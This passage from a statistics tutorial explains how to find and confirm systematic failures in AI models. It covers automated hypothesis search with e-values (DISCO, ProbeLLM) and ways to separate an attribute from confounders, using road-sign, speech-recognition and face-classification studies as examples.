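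The wrapper also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Some loss is unavoidable because only half the queries are left for the search, but eBH probably adds to it. Each hypothesis gets one test on its own new queries, so the p-values should be nearly independent, and ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would also be valid. With eight hypotheses and a 10% target, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts a lone finding at p = 0.0125. The researchers used a "boosted" eBH, which raises the e-values when their null distribution is known, but with κ = 0.5 a lone finding would still need a p-value of about 0.001. E-values are more useful when the search can return to a hypothesis.

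### How DISCO works

DISCO, the researchers' own method, combines searching and testing. Each run has a budget of 400 to 900 queries, divided into rounds of 20 to 50. A round has five steps:

1. A language model either proposes a new hypothesis or chooses an earlier one that is still open.
2. If the hypothesis is new, a language model fixes the statistical test, the direction of the effect and the baseline rate before anyone generates queries.
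3. A separate call to a language model writes new queries. It sees the hypothesis and the earlier queries for it, but none of the answers.
4. The target model answers, and a program or a judging model scores the answers.
5. A program calculates the p-value, converts it to an e-value, and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.

DISCO freezes a hypothesis, or stops collecting data on it, when the total reaches 50 or after three rounds. In the experiments, it also abandoned any hypothesis whose total fell below 0.99. This saves queries but can discard real patterns. With 30 queries, a 10% baseline and κ = 0.5, the first round would lead DISCO to abandon about one in five patterns whose true rate is 20%.

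When the budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH using the number of hypotheses it actually tested, whereas ordinary eBH needs a maximum set in advance. In the recipe task, 900 queries in rounds of 30 allow up to 30 hypotheses, so ordinary eBH would require an e-value of 300 for a lone finding. If the search tested only ten, DISCO's threshold would be about 100.

Setting the threshold by the number of hypotheses actually tested can introduce a bias. If a false hypothesis does well in its first round by luck, the searching model may spend more rounds on it and test fewer others, which lowers the threshold that the false hypothesis has to meet.

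DISCO prevents this by showing the searching model only which bin each total falls in: below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or at least 50. A false hypothesis with a total of 2 looks the same as one with a total of 40, so the exact value can't affect how many others the search tests. Freezing limits how far each total can go, which lets the researchers calculate in advance how false hypotheses will behave.

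### The guarantee and its assumptions

Before a run, the guarantee is

false discovery rate ≤ α × *A* + *N* × *P*

Here α is the target used in eBH, and *N* is the maximum number of hypotheses. *P* is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches the freezing limit. *A* is the highest average total for false hypotheses that stay below that limit, after any permitted number of rounds. *P* and *A* come from simulation.

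The bound depends on κ and the limit. With α = 5%, 30 hypotheses, κ = 0.2, a limit of 50 and three rounds, it is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 12%. Raising κ to 0.5 and the limit to 200 lowers the bound to about 5.2%. To guarantee 5%, an analyst can use settings like these and make the eBH target slightly stricter.

The experiments used a different version, which the researchers calculate after each run from the number of hypotheses tested and the rounds spent on each. It limits the false discovery rate to 10% if no false hypothesis has reached 50. The probability that none had was at least about 97% on average, so the limit without this condition is closer to 13%.

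The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the freezing limits in advance and the searching model receives only the bins. The target model's answer must also depend only on the current query, so the guarantee fails if the target model keeps information from earlier queries or if its developer updates it during the search.

The p-values for false hypotheses must also follow a known distribution. This is easy to arrange when the true rate equals the baseline, but a null hypothesis often covers every rate up to 10%, and the true rate may be 3%. False findings are then usually rarer, but the exact calculation no longer applies. The researchers also give a bound that doesn't need the distribution, but with 30 hypotheses and a limit of 50, it adds 60 percentage points to the target.

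### Results by task

The table shows the average number of reported patterns per run that passed the later check on 100 new queries, with a 10% target. The "exact totals" version of DISCO lets the searching model see the totals and the target's answers, but its guarantee is looser. The "preset maximum" method is a similar search that uses eBH with a maximum fixed in advance. The last column gives the best of the five older searches with the eBH wrapper.

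| Task and searching model | DISCO, bins | DISCO, exact totals | Preset maximum | Best wrapped search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Recipes, GPT-4o | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Recipes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Unhedged answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Orange cats, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
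| Right-handedness, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.3 | 13.1 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Mirrored patterns, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Averaged over its two versions, DISCO found about 65% more confirmed patterns than the preset-maximum method, and its estimated false discovery rate was 2% or less on every task. Hiding the answers from the searching model didn't reduce the number of discoveries. The version with bins found more than the version with exact totals in all seven rows, although some differences were tiny. The wrapped searches could propose only a preset number of hypotheses, which also lowered their counts.

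The mirrored patterns were hard for every method. DISCO did find that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image succeeds on fewer than 90% of many-branched snowflakes, and the check confirmed it (p < 10⁻⁸). The investigator agent reported that another image model, gpt-image-2, falls below 90% on half-hidden Chinese characters, but that model got 95 out of 100 right in the check.

A high count of findings can include several versions of one weakness, as with the overlapping long-chain findings from JANUS. For example, separate findings about writing, throwing and eating may all reflect a tendency to draw nearly everyone as right-handed.

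The correction for multiple testing also mattered less on these tasks than the design suggests. A simpler method reported every hypothesis whose e-value passed a fixed threshold, regardless of how many hypotheses were tested. It found an average of 7.9 confirmed patterns on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, compared with 7.1 and 6.9 for DISCO. Only about 1% of its findings were false, although it exceeded the permitted false discovery rate in simulations where real patterns were rare. The language models probably proposed many strong, real patterns, so much of the improvement over the uncorrected searches may come from testing each stated hypothesis on new answers.

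### ProbeLLM: verified failures, untested patterns

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes more care over individual failures. Its tree search starts with questions from public benchmarks, alternates between questions on new topics and small variations on earlier ones, and favours branches where the target model has often failed. The question-writing model can search the web and run Python code to establish the correct answer, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the target's answer matches.

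Five people checked a sample of ProbeLLM's results. They rated 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with the judging model every time. Even a few wrong reference answers can matter when the tested model makes few errors. GPT-5.2 got about 29% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong on average. If 6.4% of the reference answers across all those questions were wrong, they could account for up to 22% of its apparent failures.

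ProbeLLM then groups similar failures and has a language model describe what each group shares. It gives this model typical failures and borderline failures, with each borderline failure paired with similar questions the target model answered correctly. The pairs help the model avoid an overly broad description. In one group, the target model was asked to design a database without duplicated information but stored authors' names in two places.

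The search stops after a set number of questions or failures and doesn't test how often the target fails on new examples that fit a description. In their theoretical analysis, Huang and colleagues count a pattern as confirmed if at least one variation on a failed question also fails. This requirement is very weak, because a model that fails at random on 10% of questions would fail at least one of ten variations 65% of the time.

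ProbeLLM's error rates can't fill this gap either, because the search steers towards failures. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 86% of the questions wrong when the search started from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That figure depends on the search as well as the model. ProbeLLM's descriptions are best treated as hypotheses to test on new questions.

### What the guarantee leaves open

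DISCO's guarantee applies to the queries its language model writes, which may differ from what people really ask. A model told to produce varied examples may also still reuse a few templates. If this makes the answers within a batch correlated, the p-values will be too small, as they would be for photographs from the same drive. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not extend beyond one way of generating prompts. Their check on 100 new queries can't settle this, because the model that ran the search also wrote them. A sample of real user requests would be a better test.

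The scoring can be wrong too. A program can count the words in a recipe reliably, but a language model has to decide which hand a person in a picture is using. If the model tends to answer "right" when the hand is unclear, the same bias will appear in every batch and again in the final check, and multiplying e-values will make the false evidence grow. Sargsyan likewise points out that when an automated research system's code has seen the validation data, no correction for multiple testing can repair the biased p-value.

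Confirming a pattern does not identify its cause. DISCO found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draws right-handed people more often in sports scenes than in everyday tasks such as writing or peeling fruit. The type of activity may cause the difference, but sports scenes may also show the hands more clearly. Testing more sports scenes would confirm the pattern either way.

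## Separating an attribute from others that occur with it

The developers now label every road-sign photograph as blurred or sharp. 60 of the 100 night photographs are blurred, compared with 180 of the 900 day photographs.

| | Night photographs wrong | Day photographs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 18 of 60 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Sharp | 2 of 40 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

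The lift for night is ten points overall but zero in each of the first two rows, as it was when speed-limit signs were the hard ones. The share of blurred photographs is 40 points higher at night, and blur raises the error rate by 25 points. The difference in blur therefore accounts for the whole lift of 0.40 × 0.25, or ten points.

None of the earlier tests could have revealed this. A small p-value is evidence only against chance, and chance didn't produce this gap. More photographs would only have made the p-value smaller. A holdout set would have confirmed the gap, because new photographs from the same kinds of drive would also be blurrier at night. Some tools go no further than these tests. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* calls an attribute an "error attribute" if the model does much worse with it than without it, and doesn't adjust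 for other attributes.

Splitting the data can even reverse a gap. Suppose the classifier had missed 16 of the 60 blurred night photographs and one of the 40 sharp ones. Its error rate would be lower at night than by day for both blurred photographs (27% against 30%) and sharp ones (2.5% against 5%), but higher at night overall (17% against 10%). Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

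### Confounder or mediator

Judging by the table, darkness does not seem to cause the model's errors. Whether that is right depends on why the night photographs are blurred, and the blur has at least two possible explanations.

In the first case, the company sends its oldest van out at night, and that van's loose camera mount blurs pictures at any hour. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the van to night, from the van to blur, and from blur to errors. No arrow leaves night, because darkness does not cause errors. Blur is a confounder, and the developers should fix the mount.

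In the second case, the camera keeps its shutter open longer in the dark, so the movement of the car blurs the picture. The arrows form a chain from night to blur to errors. Blur is a mediator, and darkness causes all ten extra errors.

Comparing photographs with the same blur label gives a lift of zero under both explanations, but under the second, this adjustment removes the effect the developers were looking for. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that reversing one arrow turns confounding into mediation without changing the correlations or the statistical test, so the table can't show which explanation is correct. It is easy to adjust for a mediator by mistake because mediators, like confounders, are associated with both the suspected cause and the outcome, and analysts usually adjust for any variable that is, as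 *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* notes.

| Comparison | Meaning if the van causes the blur | Meaning if darkness causes the blur |
|---|---|---|
| All night photographs with all day photographs (10 points) | The effect of the van, mixed with any effect of darkness | The total effect of darkness |
| Night with day at the same level of blur (0 points) | The effect of darkness | The effect of darkness by routes other than blur |

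If darkness does cause the blur, both numbers are useful. The total effect of darkness indicates that better street lighting would reduce errors. Its effect other than through blur indicates that brightening the finished photographs probably wouldn't help, because the classifier already reads sharp, dark photographs as well as sharp, bright ones.

The developers can use evidence about the blur itself to decide between the two explanations. If they know which van each photograph came from, they can compare the share of blurred photographs by night and by day within each van. The share should be the same day and night if only the van matters, and higher at night if darkness matters. Exposure times, which many cameras store with the picture, would also help. If both explanations are partly true, the developers should compare night and day photographs from the same van and leave blur out of the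 adjustment. This removes the van's contribution but keeps the errors that darkness causes through blur.

### When adjustment creates a gap

Adjusting for a variable can also create a gap in error rates where there was none, if both the attribute and a separate cause of errors influence that variable. Such a variable is called a collider because the arrows from its two causes meet at it in a causal diagram.

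Suppose a dataset has 500 night and 500 day photographs, and 100 of each were taken with a dirty lens. The classifier misclassifies half of the dirty-lens photographs and 5% of the others, which is 70 errors (14%) in each group, so darkness has no effect. A program then marks a photograph as "low quality" if it is dark or was taken with a dirty lens. It marks all 500 night photographs, which have an error rate of 14%, but only the 100 dirty-lens day photographs, which have an error rate of 50%. Among low-quality photographs, darkness appears to lower the error rate by 36 percentage points.

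This mistake is hard to spot because adjusting for image quality sounds like a sensible precaution. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) discusses such "bad controls", which move an estimate away from the effect the analyst wants to measure. The same false gap appears without any adjustment if the dataset contains only low-quality photographs, perhaps because somebody assembled it from cases flagged for review. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when data are selected like this, both raw and adjusted comparisons may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about the selection.

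### Stratification and ICON²

In stratification, the method used in the first table, the analyst divides the examples into groups that are alike in the suspected confounder, calculates the lift in each group, and averages the results. One way to average is to calculate how many errors the night photographs would have had at each group's daytime error rate. That gives 60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.05 = 20 errors, the same number they actually had.

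The adjusted lift is therefore zero, but its 95% interval is about −8.5 to 8.5 points. The difference in blur is enough to explain the gap in these photographs, but there are too few photographs to rule out a separate five-point effect of darkness, which is the smallest effect the developers would act on.

*ICON2* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested an object detector on dashcam images from New York City, stratified into three equal groups by the median income of the area. Average precision, the detector's score, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. For cars, it was 48.7 in low-income areas, 49.6 in middle-income areas and 53.2 in high-income areas. For pedestrians, it fell as income rose, from 38.6 to 37.3 to 29.7.

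Their method, ICON², first ranks the possible confounders. For object size, for example, it calculates the score each income group would get if size were all that mattered:

expected score = Σ (share of the group's objects that are of a given size) × (detector's score on objects of that size)

These expected scores differ between income groups only if the detector is sensitive to size and the groups contain different mixes of sizes, which are the two conditions a confounder has to meet. ICON² then calculates the real score for every combination of income and size, measures the spread of the three income groups' scores at each size, and averages those spreads.

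| Objects | Attribute held fixed | Spread between income groups before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Size | 2.38 | 1.20 |
| Trucks | Size | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| Pedestrians | Occlusion | 4.80 | 4.45 |
| Pedestrians | Size | 4.80 | 5.89 |
| Cars | Time of day | 2.38 | 2.38 |

Holding apparent size fixed roughly halved the spread for cars and trucks. Cars in the images from poorer areas more often appeared small, and the detector is worse at finding small cars. Most of the pedestrian gap remained unexplained. The spreads are standard deviations, although Sudhakar and colleagues describe the results as reductions in variance.

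The rise from 4.80 to 5.89 could mean that differences in size had made the pedestrian gap look smaller. It could also be noise, because splitting the data leaves fewer objects in each group, and noisy scores differ even when the true scores are equal. The remaining gap of 1.20 for cars probably includes some noise for the same reason. The researchers had too few images to hold two attributes fixed at once, and they make no causal claim.

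The suggested repair depends on the reason for the correlation. If cars in poorer areas really look smaller from the road, the detector needs to get better at detecting small objects. But the dataset also had disproportionately many night images from low-income areas, which may only reflect how people collected the images. In that case, the suggested repair is to collect a more balanced dataset.

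### What an adjusted gap says about the model

Pfohl and colleagues hold a property *V* fixed by reweighting the data. To evaluate a model on a group *a*, they weight every example in the whole dataset in proportion to P(*a* | *V*), the probability that an example with its value of *V* belongs to the group. The weighted dataset then has the same mix of *V* as the group, and they compare the model's performance on the two.

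In the road-sign data, a blurred photograph gets a weight of 60/240 and a sharp one gets 40/760. With these weights, the error rate of the whole dataset is 20%, the same as for the night photographs, so the adjusted gap is again zero.

How two groups differ determines whether holding something fixed should remove the gap between them. Pfohl and colleagues show this for models that don't receive the group as an input. If only the mix of inputs differs, holding the inputs fixed removes the gap. If the groups differ only in how common each correct answer is, as when a disease is more common in one group but looks the same on a scan in both, holding the correct answer fixed removes it. If the disease also looks different in the two groups, neither adjustment is generally enough, even for the best possible model. A gap that remains after adjustment therefore doesn't prove that the model was badly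 trained.

A gap that disappears doesn't prove that the model is good, either. The road-sign classifier may do badly on blurred photographs because its developers trained it mostly on sharp ones, but its error rates by night and by day would still match at each level of blur. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't distinguish errors caused by a poor fit from those that even the best model would make.

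The method was also tried on US census data to compare racial and ethnic groups. People's recorded characteristics accounted for more of the performance gaps between these groups in a model that predicts income than in one that predicts enrolment in public health insurance. Nobody knows the true causal diagram behind such data, so the result is a clue about where to look for an explanation.

### Regression on every attribute

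Stratification quickly runs out of examples. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 groups, which leaves an average of about three night photographs in each. Regression copes with more attributes by assuming that their effects follow a simple formula. A logistic model of the errors is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + β₁ × night + β₂ × blur

where *p* is the probability of an error, and "night" and "blur" are each 1 or 0. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio for night among photographs with the same blur label. Without the blur term, β₁ is 0.81, which corresponds to the odds ratio of 2.25 from the basic test. With it, β₁ is 0 and the odds ratio is 1, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.79. The odds ratio for blur is 8.1.

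An analyst can read β₁ as the effect of darkness only under several conditions:

- The model has to account for everything that influences both whether a photograph comes from a night drive and whether the classifier gets it wrong, and the labels for those things have to be accurate.
- It has to leave out colliders, and also mediators unless the analyst wants only the effect by other routes.
- Darkness has to multiply the odds of an error by the same amount in every group. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, stresses this assumption. If darkness matters more for blurred signs, the model needs an extra term, β₃ × night × blur.
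- The dataset has to contain comparable night and day photographs.
- The calculation has to allow for errors that go together, such as those from a single drive. For speech data, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes mixed-effects regression, which can account for differences between speakers as well as for recorded attributes.

Even when the regression meets these conditions for night, its other coefficients may measure a different kind of effect. People often put all their attributes into one regression and read the results as a ranked list of causes. Epidemiologists call this the Table 2 fallacy, a name that *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces to a 2013 article by Westreich and Greenland. If darkness causes blur, the odds ratio of 8.1 reflects the full effect of blur, while the odds ratio of 1 for night leaves out the effect darkness has by causing blur.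 Someone who ranked the causes by odds ratio would dismiss darkness, although it caused ten errors.

*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* gives an example from public health. Education affects people's occupations, occupation affects income, and all three affect health. In a regression that includes all three, the coefficient for income can reflect its full effect, but the coefficient for education covers only the part of education's effect that doesn't pass through occupation or income. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different attribute generally requires a different model.

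An odds ratio can change when the analyst adds a cause of errors to the statistical model, even if that cause is unrelated to the attribute. This is why the GSM-Symbolic rerun gave two different odds ratios for phi-2, although every question template appeared both as an original and as variants. A change in the odds ratio after adjustment is therefore not enough to show confounding. Differences in error rates don't have this problem.

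### Matched speakers

In matching, analysts pair each example that has the attribute with a similar one that lacks it, and discard the rest. Exact matches on several properties are rare, so analysts often match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that an example has the attribute given its other properties.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) used this method to test transcription systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The researchers started with about 4,400 snippets from each group. They used a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a snippet came from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the length of the recording. They then paired snippets from the two groups that had nearly identical probabilities, which left 2,141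 in each group.

The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Averaged over the five systems, it was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Age, gender and length can't explain this gap, because the matched groups were alike in all three.

The speakers might still have used different words, so Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and about the same age had said in identical words. The gap remained even for Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, which had a word error rate of 13% for the Black speakers and 7% for the white speakers. This suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary or grammar.

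The racial gap in word error rates appears to arise partly through dialect. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 snippets from Black speakers. Rochester had 0.05 features per word and a median word error rate of 20%, Washington had 0.09 and 31%, and Princeville, North Carolina, had 0.19 and 38%. Adjusting for dialect would probably shrink the measured gap, but people who speak the dialect would still get the same poor transcripts.

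These results describe systems from 2019, but more recent evidence also shows a gap. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a home healthcare study by Zolnoori and colleagues in which an Amazon system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 people. The models' error rates were about twice as high for men as for women, and higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group. The paper then compared only groups that differed in a single recorded attribute, such as men and women of the same age group, ethnicity, first language and social background. The overall differences by gender and age were no longer statistically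 significant, but error rates were still higher than average for Black speakers and lower than average for white speakers. Men in the dataset were far more likely than women to be Black, which probably explains much of the original gender gap.

The evidence for a racial gap is stronger than the evidence against a gender gap. Splitting 593 people by five attributes leaves very small groups, and Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a ten-point difference takes about 35 speakers in each group. More recordings of the same speakers can't make up for having too few speakers.

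### Attributes that never occur apart

Every method of adjustment needs examples in which the attributes occur separately. Suppose all the night photographs were blurred and all the day photographs sharp, with error rates of 30% and 5%. The 25-point difference could be due to blur, darkness, or both.

Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, prove this for four yes-or-no attributes when the data contain only examples with all four and examples with none. They assume that each attribute adds its own contribution to the average result:

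average with all four − average with none = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄

The data determine only the total on the left. Assigning the whole gap to *c*₁ and zero to the others fits perfectly, and so does assigning a quarter to each. More examples of the same two kinds wouldn't help, because every division with the right total would fit them equally well.

Without further assumptions, the analyst needs examples that differ in one attribute at a time. Demirel and colleagues show that this takes at least one baseline combination, plus one more for each additional value an attribute can take. Four yes-or-no attributes require at least five of the 16 possible combinations. To measure the separate effects of night and blur, the analyst would need only sharp day, blurred day and sharp night photographs. Testing whether night and blur make each other's effects worse would also require blurred night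 photographs.

Near-perfect overlap between the attributes is almost as bad. If 98 of the 100 night photographs were blurred and only 18 of the 900 day photographs were, the data would contain two sharp night photographs. Night could be compared with day separately among blurred and sharp photographs, but with error rates of 30% for blurred and 5% for sharp photographs, the best average of the two comparisons would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. A regression program would still print a coefficient for night, but its confidence interval would be very wide.

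In Fair-speech, all the native Mandarin speakers were Asian and almost all the native Spanish speakers were Hispanic, so nobody could separate language from ethnicity in those groups. Herron and colleagues therefore compared ethnic groups only among native English speakers. That comparison also explained why several groups of non-native speakers had lower error rates than native speakers. The models did worse on Black native speakers than on any other group, which raised the average error rate for native speakers.

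Koenecke and colleagues could not use matching to separate race from region, because all their Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all their white speakers in California. Their evidence against a regional explanation is indirect. Error rates were similar in two very different parts of California, and they rose with the use of dialect.

Lack of overlap can also make a real gap seem to disappear. Pfohl and colleagues found that when two groups have almost no inputs in common, holding the inputs fixed appears to explain any difference between them, whatever the real cause. In the road-sign case, if only night photographs are blurred, reweighting the dataset to match their blur gives every day photograph a weight of zero. The method then compares the night photographs with themselves and finds no gap.

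### A confounder measured badly

The blur labels have been perfect so far. Suppose instead that a program labels blur with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that its mistakes are unrelated to darkness and to the classifier's errors.

| | Night photographs wrong | Day photographs wrong | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled blurred | 28.1% of 52 | 21.7% of 216 | 6.4 points |
| Labelled sharp | 11.3% of 48 | 6.3% of 684 | 4.9 points |

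The adjusted lift should be zero, but it is 5.7 points when the analyst weights the two rows by the number of night photographs. That is more than half of the original gap, and the developers would act on it. The program mislabels some photographs in both rows, and because night photographs are blurrier, more of the night photographs it labels sharp are really blurred. Random mistakes in the night labels would shrink the lift for night, but random mistakes in the blur labels leave part of the confounding in place.

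*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that adjusting for an imperfect measure of a confounder can leave a misleading correlation. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to almost zero after adjustment for the recorded temperature. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, in which only 40% of the variation reflected the real temperature, reduced the correlation only to 0.33. With these ratings, the link between ice cream and deaths remained statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

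Larger samples make this problem worse, because any remaining confounding is more likely to produce a statistically significant result. In the road-sign example, ten times as many photographs would give the false 5.7-point lift a p-value below 0.0001. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that even when 80% of the variation in each measure is real, a study of 30,000 people with correlations of only 0.2 would find a false effect 25% of the time. An analyst who plans to adjust for blur should therefore check the blur labels as carefully as the night labels.

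### Confounders nobody recorded

Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, set out to "prove" the implausible claim that drinking alcohol leads directly to sniffing glue, petrol and other inhalants. In a US survey of 56,705 people, each extra day of drinking per week was linked to a rise of between 9% and 23% in the use of all 11 inhalants, after adjustment for age, sex, income, education, health and other standard factors.

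Press then added use of marijuana, seven hallucinogens and cigarettes to the regression. The links grew weaker at each step, and eight lost statistical significance. Three remained after adjustment for more than 20 variables. The likely explanation is a trait such as thrill-seeking, which the survey didn't measure and the recorded variables only partly reflect.

To see how slowly such a link fades, Press simulated people with one hidden trait that influences their answers to every question, while no answer affects any other. If *r* is the correlation between any two answers, and *k* is the number of answers in the regression, including the one under study, its false coefficient is roughly

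β₁ ≈ 3*r* / *k*

With *r* = 0.1 and no adjustment, this gives a log odds ratio of 0.30, or an odds ratio of 1.35. Adjusting for four other answers reduces the odds ratio to 1.06, and adjusting for nine reduces it to 1.03, but it never reaches 1. So if an estimate keeps shrinking as the analyst adds variables, the analysis may still be missing something.

Another check is to test an attribute that shouldn't affect the error rate. Voices change little during middle age, so Herron and colleagues treated the high error rate for people aged 31 to 45 as a sign that the age groups differed in some other way. The road-sign developers could compare photographs taken on odd and even dates. A clear gap would mean that the two sets of drives differed in something other than the date.

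Some missing properties are recorded in other databases. *On Explaining Confounding Bias* (Youngmann, Cafarella and colleagues, 2022) presents MESA, a program that searches outside sources for attributes that explain a correlation. In one example, the association between European software developers' country and salary fell from 2.6 to 0.03, where zero means no association, when MESA held income inequality and population density fixed. However, those two figures together nearly identify a country, so the drop may partly come from a lack of overlap between countries. For the road signs, the model's developers could use the recorded times and places to add weather records and maps of street lighting.

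When the missing property isn't available anywhere, the analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the association. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) describes a rule that Cornfield and colleagues published in 1959, during the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. A confounder can completely explain an association only if its links to the attribute and to the outcome are each at least as strong as that association, measured by the risk ratio. The risk ratio for night is 2.0. Blur is three times as common at night and makes errors six times as likely, so it meets both conditions.

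Ding and VanderWeele later sharpened the rule. If the two links have risk ratios *a* and *b*, the confounder can produce a risk ratio of at most

*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

For blur this is 18/8, or 2.25, just enough to account for the observed risk ratio (RR) of 2.0. If the two links are equally strong, each has to reach RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) to account for the observed ratio, which is 3.4 for night. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls this number the E-value. It is unrelated to the e-values used in automated searches.

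The road-sign data are also compatible with a true risk ratio as low as 1.3, the bottom of the 95% interval. A confounder would need risk ratios of only about 1.9 with both the suspected cause and the errors to bring that down to 1. Nobody recorded the vans' speeds, and emptier roads could easily make high speeds twice as common at night.

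## Changing the attribute to see whether the errors change

Editing a photograph controls for confounders, including those nobody recorded. The edited copy shows the same sign, photographed from the same van at the same speed, so any difference in the classifier's answers must come from the edit.

### Darkening and blurring 400 photographs

The developers take 400 sharp day photographs, 20 of which the classifier gets wrong, and make a darkened copy of each.

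| | Darkened copy right | Darkened copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 368 | 12 |
| Original wrong | 9 | 11 |

Errors rise from 20 to 23, or from 5% to 5.75%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 21 photographs whose result changed. If darkening does neither harm nor good on balance, each of those changes is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The p-value is therefore the probability that 21 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 9:

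*p* = 2 × [C(21, 12) + C(21, 13) + … + C(21, 21)] / 2²¹ ≈ 0.66

A significant result would have required a split of at least 16 to 5.

Blurring the same photographs, by contrast, turns 106 right answers wrong and six wrong answers right. Errors rise from 20 to 120, or 30% of the photographs. The p-value is about 10⁻²⁴.

The size of the effect matters here too. If *b* answers turn wrong and *c* turn right among *n* photographs,

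change in error rate = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

The change is 25 points for blur, with a 95% interval from 20 to 30, and 0.75 points for darkening, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.0. The darkening interval excludes the five-point effect the developers would act on. The comparison of night and day photographs at the same level of blur couldn't rule out an effect of that size. An edit may still have similar effects on photographs from the same drive, so the developers should resample whole drives when they calculate these intervals.

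Darkening also corrected nine of the 20 original errors, so if the developers had edited only the failures, they would have found that it fixes 45% of them. Some answers are close calls that almost any edit to the image can change. An experiment therefore has to edit the photographs the classifier got right as well as those it got wrong. The same problem weakens the evidence from tests that edit only errors, such as the removal of distractors in Errudite.

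### What a darkened photograph leaves out

The experiment shows that darkening a sharp, finished photograph has little effect on this classifier. It doesn't rule out night driving as a cause of the errors, because a darkened day photograph lacks the headlight glare, extra electronic noise and longer-exposure blur of a real night photograph. If that blur causes the ten extra errors at night, darkening day photographs won't reproduce them.

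To measure the total effect of darkness, the developers would have to photograph the same signs by day and by night, using the same van, camera and speed. They could analyse those pairs with McNemar's test too.

The result also applies only to sharp photographs and to the amount of darkening the developers chose. Darkness might matter more when a picture is already blurred. The developers could test this by comparing the model's errors on four versions of each photograph (original, darkened, blurred, and both darkened and blurred). They could also try several levels of darkening to see whether errors increase only when a photograph is as dark as an unlit road.

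### The dispute over gender classifiers

Researchers have edited photographs to look for the cause of a well-known disparity in face analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test set contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, with accuracy gaps of more than 20 points each, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). Comparing groups couldn't show whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone or to something that went with it.

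Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested the effect of skin tone directly on a close copy of the parliament dataset. IBM's classifier correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. They changed only the brightness of the skin, because the skin's colour components hardly differ between lighter and darker people. One method shifted the brightness of every skin pixel by the same amount, and the other, which looked more realistic, reshaped the range of brightness to match a different person's skin.

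Lightening the photographs of 212 darker-skinned women corrected five answers with the simple method and nine with the realistic one. Darkening 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one. In 2019, Muthukumar, in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, repeated the test on an openly available classifier. Lightening corrected eight and ten answers out of 177. (The face-detection software had failed to find a face in another 35 photographs of darker-skinned women, 16.5% of the total, compared with 8.4% for lighter-skinned women.)

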